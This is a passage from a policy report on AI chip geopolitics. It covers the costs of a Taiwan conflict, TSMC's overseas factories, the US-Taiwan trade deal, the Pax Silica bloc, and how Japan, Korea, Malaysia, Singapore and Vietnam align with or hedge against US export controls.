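| Institute for Economics & Peace, 2023 | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Year-long blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year |

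World output fell by about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020. In early 2026, Bloomberg Economics updated its estimate of what a war over Taiwan would cost to about $10.6 trillion, similar to its earlier figure.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated the trade and revenue that a blockade of Taiwan would directly disrupt. Its figure is a minimum because it leaves out sanctions, any military response and most knock-on effects. About $1.6 trillion of it is sales that makers of cars, phones and other products would lose for lack of chips. Those lost sales exceed the lost output, because the price of a car includes parts bought from other firms.

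Bloomberg Economics estimated lost output instead. Besides the loss of Taiwanese chips, its war scenario includes a breakdown in trade between China and America's allies and a fall in financial markets. These assumptions and the scale of the fighting explain most of the difference. Rhodium's estimate and Bloomberg's 2024 figures predate much of the spending on AI data centres, so they probably understate what the United States would lose now.

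### How much of China's loss would come from chips?

In Bloomberg's 2024 model, a war over Taiwan cuts China's output by 16.7% in the first year and US output by 6.7%. Much of China's loss would come from the collapse of its trade with rich countries, which would happen even if Taiwan made no chips. The estimate is therefore weaker support for the silicon shield than it first appears.

US export controls have also reduced what China would lose by attacking Taiwan. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth by 2025. Beijing seems to be planning for an AI industry without TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for advanced chips.

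The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose work Pham and Scholten discuss, argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. If Chinese leaders believe the United States will keep them from buying Taiwan's best chips even in peacetime, the threat of losing those chips in a war does little to deter an attack.

A war could even improve China's relative position in AI hardware. Huawei now produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But if Taiwan's factories stopped, most of Nvidia's output would stop too, while Huawei could continue as long as it had enough memory. The United States would keep a huge lead in installed chips but lose most of its lead in new ones.

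China would still lose a lot if an attack cut off Taiwan's chips, because its factories put them into phones, computers and cars, and the American controls don't cover most of these chips. But the controls have weakened the deterrent effect of accelerators, and any assessment of whether the controls are worthwhile should include this drawback.

### Would the United States fight over chips?

The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it has a growing commercial interest in the island. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan.

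Relying on Taiwan's chips would not necessarily lead the United States to go to war. American forces could defend Taiwan and still lose the chips, because the fighting would close the factories. A president concerned mainly with the supply of AI chips might instead press Taiwan for concessions or try to settle the dispute directly with Beijing.

President Trump's behaviour in 2026 fits this less comfortable reading. When he met Xi Jinping in May, he had $11 billion of arms for Taiwan on hold and spoke against "a war that's 9,500 miles away" (Shalev 2026, *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips*). Some American commentators want to make such restraint permanent. Goldstein warns that dependence on Taiwan's chips could trap the United States (2026, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*).

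#### TSMC's factories in Arizona

Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will care less about the island as TSMC builds factories elsewhere. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where its first factory has been in volume production since late 2024. Industry estimates put that factory's output at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, less than about 2% of TSMC's total.

The Arizona factory uses a 4-nanometre process, which is advanced enough to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. The wafers have had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. It also has a factory for older kinds of chips in Japan, where it plans to add a 3-nanometre line, and is building another in Germany.

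Taiwan's government slows this movement with its "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's foreign factories must stay at least two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, so a factory abroad could then use 4-nanometre technology, with the 3-nanometre generation in between. The rule keeps production of the newest chips in Taiwan, but it doesn't limit how many chips TSMC makes abroad on older processes, and companies often build accelerators on a process a generation or two old.

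The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called that impossible. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

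For the next few years, chip factories in Arizona will do little to reduce America's stake in Taiwan. That could change considerably in the 2030s if the United States has large factories with their own packaging plants.

### The US–Taiwan deal of 2026

Taiwan has agreed to speed up this movement in return for better access to the American market. The deal consists of an investment memorandum signed in January 2026 and a trade agreement signed in February.

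Under the memorandum, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*). In September, Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20–30 billion in U.S. chip investments (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026).

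The trade agreement covers most other goods. The United States promised to cap its tariff on them at 15% in most cases, down from 20% on top of normal duties, and Taiwan promised to remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. Taiwan also plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment between 2025 and 2029, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. More than half of that is liquefied natural gas and crude oil. Buying American gas makes Taiwan less dependent on Qatar, but tankers carrying it would have just as much trouble getting through a Chinese blockade.

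The most important terms for chips concern a general semiconductor tariff that the United States is considering but has not yet imposed. It would fall under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building a factory in America could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of this tariff during construction. The allowance would fall to 1.5 times once the factory was complete, so the company would have to keep building to keep the larger allowance. For example, a company adding 10,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month during construction and 15,000 afterward.

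Much of the deal was still unsettled in early December 2026:

| Part of the deal | Position |
|---|---|
| Investment memorandum | Signed, and due to go to Taiwan's legislature together with the trade agreement |
| Trade agreement | Signed but not in force, and not yet sent to the legislature |
| General US tariff of up to 15% | Without its original legal basis since a US Supreme Court ruling in February |
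| Replacement US tariff of 15% | Proposed on 25 November, with hearings from 25 January 2027 |
| General US tariff on chips | Not yet announced |

Taiwan's government is waiting for the replacement tariff before it asks the legislature to approve the deal (謝, *美車何時進口零關稅？*, 2026). If American officials decide that Taiwan isn't keeping its promises, they may instead impose a 25% tariff on all its products (台灣好新聞, *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果 政院：台稅率為最低級別「15％不疊加」*, 2026). The proposed tariff leaves out semiconductors (陳, *美301新關稅點名台灣 稅率上限15%*, 2026). In June Cheng asked Washington to settle each company's tariff-free quota before it taxes chips, and said that until then, "the later the better" for the chip tariff (中央社, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026).

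The deal's published terms do not commit the United States to defend Taiwan. They give American companies and officials more reason to stay on good terms with Taiwan while the factories are being built, but they also help build the capacity that would one day let the United States manage without Taiwan's chips.

### How much weight does Beijing give to chips?

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987. Chinese leaders present unification as part of national rejuvenation, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this ambition does not depend on any economic benefit from the island.

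A government can want something for political reasons and still care about the economic harm of pursuing it. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large trade with Europe, and then redirected much of its energy exports to other buyers. Pham and Scholten reply that sellers of oil can find new customers more easily than buyers of advanced chips can find new suppliers. That is true, but it shows only that the harm would be great, not that it would deter Xi.

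The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry, its "silicon shield", deters one. McKinney and Harris, two American scholars of security policy, argue in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) that China formerly had several reasons not to invade, each sufficient on its own, including the lack of an army able to do it quickly. TSMC was far less important in December 2000 than it is today, but Scobell and Wortzel, introducing papers from a conference held that month, already described a widespread belief that the economic cost would stop China.

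In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed think tank in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She does not speak for Xi, but her remark suggests that some influential people in Beijing think the factories might be useful to China after a seizure.

Taiwan's government relies on chips for deterrence but is also building up a drone industry (Campbell 2026, *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*). Chips make a full-scale war more damaging for Beijing and American involvement somewhat more likely, but drones and missiles affect whether an invasion would succeed.

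### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States deter China from invading by announcing in advance that they would destroy TSMC's factories if it did. If China invaded and won, it would gain an island without its most valuable industry and suffer a chip shortage for years after the fighting ended. McKinney and Harris thought this could damage the Communist Party's standing at home.

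Military theorists call a threat to destroy TSMC deterrence by punishment, because it increases the harm an attacker would suffer even if it succeeded, whereas deterrence by denial makes success less likely. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, explains that a deterrent depends on how severe the threatened harm is and how likely the threat is to be carried out. The harm from destroying TSMC would certainly be severe, but the threat is less believable because, once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan would be wrecking its own economy with no guarantee that they would leave.

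McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would automatically destroy Taiwan's chip factories once an invasion was confirmed. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm, a cyberattack or a limited clash over an outlying island could also lead to the destruction of factories the whole world depends on.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* opposes demolishing TSMC's factories because Taiwan's forces would need their chips to build missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. The missile argument is not very strong, since most missiles use older kinds of chips and Taiwan could spare those production lines. The case for an embargo is better. Governments can lift an embargo if China withdraws, which gives Beijing a reason to stop, but nobody can quickly rebuild a demolished factory.

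The plan would also add little, since an invasion would cut the factories off from foreign machines, parts and chemicals anyway. Announcing it would mostly antagonise the people it is meant to protect. When an American congressman raised the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

### What other countries could still buy

If a blockade or an invasion stopped all production in Taiwan, a buyer in Malaysia or New Zealand might notice little for the first few weeks, because chips already shipped would still be arriving. After that, supply would depend mainly on how many accelerators other places could package.

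Logic dies would be a smaller problem than TSMC's dominance suggests. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 needs two large dies, and a wafer yields about 50 good ones, Nvidia needs:

5,900,000 × 2 ÷ 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 19,700 wafers a month

That is close to what the Arizona factory can make. But other customers have already booked much of its capacity, and it can't yet make the 3-nanometre dies in Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Intel, Samsung and Amkor can do some of the advanced packaging outside Taiwan, but new packaging equipment would take most of a year to arrive.

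A rough forecast is possible if we assume four things. Chips already outside Taiwan cover one month of normal deliveries. Companies elsewhere can then package 5% of the normal number. New equipment raises this to 10%, 15% and then 20% over the last three months of the year. South Korea's memory factories keep working throughout.

| Period | World deliveries compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Third month | 5% |
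| Twelfth month | 20% |
| Whole first year | 15% |

The 5% is a guess, since companies don't publish the figure, but doubling it would raise the year's total to only about 19%. If the war spread to South Korea or Japan, even this supply might stop. A customs quarantine that let most ships through might barely reduce deliveries.

A smaller economy would get much less than 15%. American companies design nearly all of these chips, and the US government already requires that sales to China not delay American orders. In a severe shortage, it could easily extend that condition to sales to all other countries. A small buyer would probably get almost no new accelerators from the second month until well after the fighting ended.

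Supply would also recover slowly. Turning a logic die into a finished accelerator takes about 16 weeks, so a three-month blockade could leave buyers short for about seven months, or longer if power cuts had ruined unfinished wafers. A buyer that had reserved time on accelerators already installed in other countries would be much better off than one still waiting for a delivery.

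## Alignment: joining the US system of controls

A small buyer could try to move up the queue for chips by joining the US system of controls. Alignment means adopting another state's controls, or joining its supply-chain bloc, in return for access or protection. It differs from compliance, as when TSMC follows US rules because it needs American machines, whatever Taiwan's government thinks of those rules. It also differs from a military alliance. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States but still has to ask permission to supply its own companies' factories in China.

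Governments have aligned by writing similar controls into their own law, by accepting export-control clauses in a trade agreement, or by joining an American-led group.

### Matching controls in Japan and Taiwan

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, nine months after the first US restrictions on such machines. The list includes equipment for cleaning, coating and etching wafers, and for inspecting the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Exporters can use simplified licences for 42 friendly countries and territories but need individual approval for China, though the Japanese government deliberately avoided naming China. The US government had pressed for the change because a Chinese foundry that could no longer buy from Applied Materials might otherwise have ordered from Tokyo Electron.

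In return for Japan's alignment, BIS exempted exports from Japan when it extended its authority over foreign-made equipment in December 2024. Tokyo Electron therefore applies to its own government for licences. That government has reason to consider Japanese jobs and profits as well as American security.

The controls cost Japanese toolmakers little at first. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year before the rule to nearly half by mid-2024, as Chinese factories bought older kinds of machine that the list did not cover.

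Taiwan took a similar step in June 2025, when its trade authorities added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 other organisations to their own list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need their government's approval to send controlled goods to Huawei or SMIC. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so the listing mattered more for smaller firms whose products contain no American technology. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that Taiwanese construction and chemical companies were helping to build chip factories linked to Huawei. Taiwanese prosecutors can also enforce the controls inside Taiwan, which American officials cannot do.

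No published American concession followed directly from Taiwan's listing. Taiwan had its own reasons to keep technology from Chinese chipmakers, so it may not have asked for one.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea depends on an American exception but has no equivalent controls of its own. By common estimates, Samsung makes at least a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both factories need American machines and spare parts.

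BIS gave the two companies a one-year exemption in October 2022 and open-ended approval a year later. On 29 August 2025 it announced that the approval would end, four days after President Lee Jae-myung met President Trump in Washington and a month after South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the United States. BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

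The annual approvals that BIS granted for 2026 spared the companies most of that paperwork but did not restore the security of the old arrangement, because a memory factory has to order machines well over a year before it needs them. Unlike Japan, South Korea had not matched the American equipment controls, and BIS left it out of the December 2024 exemption. Matching them would have given South Korean toolmakers more freedom, but it probably wouldn't have protected the factories in China, which use American equipment regardless of South Korean law.

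### The export-control clauses in Malaysia's trade agreement

Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the US–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would align with all unilateral export controls the United States has in force. It would also have to stop its companies from "backfilling", or selling restricted buyers the goods that American firms are no longer allowed to sell them.

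This goes further than Japan's approach, because Japan chose the 23 types of equipment on its list and can change it. Malaysia would be promising to follow rules that BIS writes and often changes, unless "in force" refers only to the controls that existed when the agreement was signed. Similarly, under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds, Malaysia is supposed to adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysian ministers said this would apply only where the two countries shared the concern, and would not override Malaysia's sovereign interests. China's commerce ministry told Malaysia in November 2025 that it had serious concerns about the agreement.

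The clauses probably do not bind Malaysia at present. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, and there is no public sign that they had done so by early December 2026. Malaysia also has less reason to hurry than in 2025, because the main American concession was to hold a general tariff at 19%, and the Supreme Court removed that tariff's legal basis in February 2026.

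The agreement does not guarantee Malaysia any accelerators, even if it takes effect. Washington can still use it as leverage by offering better terms under any future tariffs to countries that honor such deals.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group that the US State Department set up to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the group's first declaration as "non-binding" and lists seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

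The signatories' main promise to one another is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, meaning everything from chips and data centres to finished applications. This commits them only to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner.

Two versions of the declaration are in circulation. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* commits the partners to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern". A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website refers to "excessive dependencies" and leaves out both the mention of countries of concern and a tribute to President Trump. It is unclear which version the first seven governments signed. Neither version names China, but the softer one would be much easier for a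 country that trades heavily with China to accept.

The group grew quickly. The European Union signed in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to work with global partners on AI and supply-chain security. By early December, Pax Silica had 27 members, counting the EU as one and including the Netherlands, which joined as a "non-signing partner". The Asia-Pacific members apart from the United States are Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading chips, takes part as an observer and has not signed the group's founding text, probably because most members don't recognise it as a state.

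A larger group of 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity at the June summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

Funding has been slower to arrive. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but found "few tangible outcomes to date" after the June summit. He describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which each partner deals mainly with Washington. The proposed investors include SoftBank of Japan and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, so partners may have to help pay for the benefits they hope for.

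One project could directly affect chip exports. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that checks cargo records, starting in Panama. The system would use cryptographic proofs of a shipment's contents and software that rates its risk, and qualifying cargo would clear customs faster. Bean notes that a later phase may include Indonesia, which is not a member, and that the tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips. Honest Indonesian importers might benefit, but a company wrongly marked as risky would need a way to appeal.

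#### The Philippine hub

The Philippines joined in April 2026 and offered land for a planned industrial hub of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila, for chip packaging, electronics and AI. This could be a good trade for a country that makes no accelerators and has few other ways to attract the industry.

In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the agency that manages the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports large demonstrations against the hub in November. Farmers' groups fear losing their land, and other opponents worry that the site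 would become a target in a war.

### Who signed the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered a smaller group of partners in San Francisco to sign a second text. Reports differ on whether Singapore was among them.

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, along with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists these ten signatories, following a press release from the State Department, which organised the signing. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, includes a State Department photograph with the same ten names in its caption. The Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* relays a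 Financial Times report that names nine countries and does not mention Singapore, but that list was not presented as complete.

The Philippines did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, although it belongs to Pax Silica. The Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. They may not have done so, since the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted only nine American partners on 25 November, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The newspaper called them an "exclusive small circle".

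The new declaration is more specific than the first about what needs protection. It covers sensitive technology, including materials, components and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their national rules in both areas and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

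Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, so the governments that signed it have no legal duty to act. A common list of sensitive technologies could still lead to common controls later. If the working groups draw one up, each signatory will find it harder to explain why it doesn't restrict what is on the list.

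### American AI systems for export

Export controls restrict who can get American chips, while the American AI Exports Program is meant to increase the number of countries that use them. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the program, and the department opened it that October.

Groups of companies propose complete packages to sell abroad, which must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, for example for schools or hospitals. Each group names its target countries and the government support it needs. The government can then help with loans, guarantees, investment and diplomacy. Helberg explained the aim in a speech at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank: "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as the front end of the same effort, partly intended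 to contain Chinese technology.

A financed package from a single group of suppliers could save years of work for a country without AI companies of its own, but it would also make the country more dependent on those suppliers. A ministry that buys the whole package may find that its applications work only with one company's models and cloud. If it bought just the chips from Nvidia, it could run a Chinese or Indian model on them and switch to another later.

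Joining the programme also does not exempt participants from export licensing, because the presidential order requires every package to comply with US export controls. Under the November 2026 rule, a Thai company running the data centre would need a licence that an American cloud company would not. The programme and the rule therefore encourage Southeast Asian governments to accept American operators, an arrangement that would let these governments use AI systems but give them little control over the hardware.

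### What partners got, and what secures it

The bargains so far look very uneven:

| State | What it gave | What it got | What secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Licences on 23 types of equipment | Exemption from US licensing of its equipment exports | Japan could loosen its own controls |
| Taiwan | A ban on unlicensed sales to Huawei and SMIC | No published concession | Its role as the main chipmaker |
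| South Korea | Large investments; membership of Pax Silica | Yearly permission to supply its factories in China | American need for Korean memory |
| India | Signatures on both declarations | A promise of access to American technology | Its large market |
| Philippines | Land for an industrial hub | The prospect of investment | Very little until companies commit money |
| Malaysia | A promise to follow US controls | A tariff ceiling that has lost its purpose | An agreement apparently not yet in force |

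None of these governments could sue to keep what it got. Pax Silica has no tribunal, and BIS can end an exemption by publishing a rule. The Export Control Reform Act also shields BIS's decisions from most of the court review that applies to other US agencies, so even an American exporter would have trouble challenging a change.

A promise that no court will enforce can still be reliable if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. If BIS ended Japan's exemption, Japan could stop coordinating its licensing with Washington, which would give Chinese foundries a new source of chipmaking machines. The United States therefore has its own reason to keep the exemption. South Korea has similar leverage through its memory chips, but using it would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix. Washington grants South Korea's permissions a year at a time, which suggests it doesn't expect Seoul to use that leverage.

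India's gain is harder to judge. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule put India in the second tier, with a national cap. The Carnegie Endowment observed in March that Pax Silica offered access instead, with no licence requirement attached "yet". BIS has so far not listed India among the countries where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. But the Trump administration dropped the caps for everyone nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so membership can't be the reason they were dropped.

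### Singapore

Singapore is the strongest counterexample to the idea that joining the bloc brings access. The United States invited it to the first Pax Silica summit, and it signed both declarations. Yet most companies in Singapore need a licence for advanced chips under the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule is dated 15 November 2026, the day of the signing in San Francisco.

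A comparison across the region suggests that membership had little to do with who was put under the new requirement:

| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Licence needed because of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, India, Japan, South Korea | Member | Signed | No |
| Singapore | Member | Signed | Yes |
| Philippines | Member | Not signed | No |
| Taiwan | Observer | Not signed | No |
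| New Zealand | Outside | Not signed | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Outside | Not signed | Yes |

New Zealand kept its access without joining, but Singapore lost some of its access even though it joined. Other signatories were affected too. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which have long included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the ten signatories in San Francisco are therefore places where many buyers need a licence.

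The US government may not have seen any contradiction. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, in response to the Megaspeed affair and the Singapore server cases. In their view, a licence requirement protects sensitive technology from illicit transfer, as the San Francisco signatories had just agreed to do.

Singapore had also only partly aligned. It joined the group but kept its policy of not enforcing other countries' unilateral export controls. When asked in parliament in January about Singapore's contributions, the companies involved and the targets, the digital ministry named none of them (MDDI, 2026). The ministry again stressed that the declaration was non-binding, so Singapore had little reason to expect its partner to treat it as a firm commitment.

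Matching US controls might not have spared Singapore. Malaysia already required its own export permit for American AI chips and had signed a trade agreement with much stricter clauses, yet BIS put it under the same requirement. Malaysia's controls were recent and covered only chips leaving the country, so its case is not a full test. Japan did best, but Singapore can copy only its mature controls, not its alliance with the US or its machines that Washington wanted kept from China.

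Singapore's membership may still help it negotiate exceptions. Garekar reports that within hours of the announcement, Singapore's ministries said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies". That phrase closely resembles the promise in the first Pax Silica declaration. BIS could make the promise specific by giving audited Singaporean operators the exemption that American companies already have. Beyond its signature, Singapore can offer inspections of its data centres, regular proof of where chips are, and the evidence its police have gathered on companies that Washington is also investigating.

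## Hedging between the United States and China

Singapore signed both American declarations but does not enforce US export controls as such. Many political scientists would call this hedging, which means keeping workable ties with rival powers so that no outcome of their rivalry is ruinous. The term comes from finance, where an investor who owns shares may also buy something that gains value if the shares fall. The investor pays for that protection, and a hedging state likewise gives up part of what it could gain by committing to one side.

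### What counts as hedging

Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, gave one of the best-known accounts of hedging in a 2008 article on how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. He described it as following several policies that offset one another when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. His later work distinguishes "returns-maximizing" policies, such as welcoming a power's investment, which bring benefits if relations with it stay good, from "risk-contingency" policies, such as military exercises with its rival, which limit the damage if relations worsen.

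Korea Economic Institute's *Introduction Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) explains that Kuik places hedging between two extremes, balancing and bandwagoning, according to how far a weaker state rejects or accepts a big power. Neutrality and ordinary commercial diversification are also easy to confuse with it:

| Strategy | What the state or its companies do | What it might look like in computing |
|---|---|---|
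| Balancing | Arm or form alliances against a power they see as a threat | Banning Chinese chips and clouds |
| Bandwagoning | Side with a rising or stronger power for profit or safety | Building every public system on that power's technology |
| Neutrality | Stay out of the powers' conflicts | Applying the same rules to American and Chinese companies |
| Diversification | Buy from several suppliers to save money or avoid delays | Ordering from both Nvidia and AMD |
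| Hedging | Prepare for opposite political outcomes and accept the cost | Paying for a second AI system in case the first loses its supply |

Buying from more than one supplier can leave a buyer just as exposed to political risk as before. A Malaysian company that orders from both Nvidia and AMD is safer if one of them has a production problem, but it needs a US licence for either company's advanced chips.

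Scholars use the word "hedging" loosely. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) find general agreement that hedging means dealing with risk, but deep disagreement about everything else. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging* (2015), object to counting activities that require no sacrifice from a state, such as trade, since almost every country in East Asia trades with both powers. They define hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. A state that does this keeps more of its autonomy but gives up some of the protection that a clear alignment would bring. Lim and Cooper find that hedging, by this definition, is much rarer than most writers claim.

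Their objection was about security, but it also helps in judging computing policy. A country where Amazon and Alibaba both run data centres may just be a good place to do business. Its government is hedging if it keeps both despite penalties from Washington or Beijing.

Four signs of hedging are visible from outside:

- American and Chinese cloud companies both operate in the country.
- The government plans separate facilities for each side's technology.
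- Public networks use equipment from rival vendors.
- The government delays joining one power's bloc, or joins groups on both sides.

Separate facilities and delay are stronger evidence of hedging than a mix of cloud providers or vendors, because the government has to choose them and accept the expense or lost time.

### Malaysia hosts both sides

Malaysia shows all four signs. Amazon opened a group of data centres there in August 2024 and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Alibaba has run data centres in the country since 2017 and opened its third in July 2025. Malaysia's first 5G network uses equipment from Ericsson of Sweden, and its second uses Huawei and ZTE. The government is now planning two national AI systems, one American and one Chinese.

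In January 2025, Malaysia became a partner of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia. Ten months later it signed the trade agreement in which it promised to follow US export controls. It has not joined Pax Silica.

American and Chinese companies both invest heavily in Malaysia. Mustaffa reports that American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese investors for about RM38 billion. According to Teoh, people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their business, a limit that predates BIS's own restrictions on this trade.

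In *Explaining Hedging*, Kuik argues that Malaysia stays neutral overall because it fears being dragged into a conflict between the powers. He attributes the contradictions in the details of its policy mostly to domestic politics, since leaders of a multi-ethnic society need to win support in several ways at once. A government can gain votes by bringing in investment, and also by showing that it takes orders from neither Washington nor Beijing.

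Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule followed this pattern. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre companies to comply with it but insisted that Malaysia "remains open to investment". He also planned to ask American officials how the licences would apply to services for third parties, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Malaysia is obeying the controls on American chips while trying to keep Chinese investment and a Chinese source of technology.

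### Vietnam courts both and builds its own industry

In September 2023 Vietnam raised the United States to its highest diplomatic rank, which China had held since 2008. Three months later, when Xi Jinping visited Hanoi, Vietnam agreed to join China in building a "community with a shared future". Vietnam's declared defence policy rules out military alliances and foreign bases. In 2025 Vietnam sold about a third of its exports to the United States. It bought more from China than from any other country, including many of the parts for those exports.

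Vietnam's most advanced computing relies more on American technology. In 2024 the technology company FPT announced a $200 million investment in AI computing based on Nvidia chips, and it has since installed some in Vietnam and Japan. Nvidia agreed in December 2024 to open a research centre in Vietnam. Vietnam had long kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, but Reuters reported in November 2025 that Huawei and ZTE had won 5G equipment contracts worth more than $40 million in total. That is a small sum for a national network, and Ericsson and Nokia still supply the most sensitive parts.

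The government also wants Vietnam to make chips. Its September 2024 strategy aims for at least 100 design companies, ten packaging and testing plants and one small chip factory by 2030. Intel already has a very large packaging and testing plant near Ho Chi Minh City, and the American company Amkor has another near Hanoi. Viettel, a telecoms company owned by the Vietnamese military, began building the chip factory in January 2026 and plans trial production by the end of 2027.

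The factory will make older kinds of chips for uses such as telecoms equipment, so it won't reduce Vietnam's need for Nvidia's chips. It could still help the country hedge, because engineers trained there can work for Korean, American or Chinese companies, and foreign chipmakers with Vietnamese plants have a reason to lobby their own governments on Vietnam's behalf.

Vietnam may also lack free access to accelerators, although it is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. BIS extended chip licensing to Vietnam and other countries in 2023, and the November rule restored older requirements of that kind. The Vietnamese government says President Trump promised Vietnam's leader, To Lam, in February 2026 that he would have the country removed from restrictive US export lists. Unless that has happened, Vietnamese buyers probably need licences too.

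### The Philippines moves towards Washington

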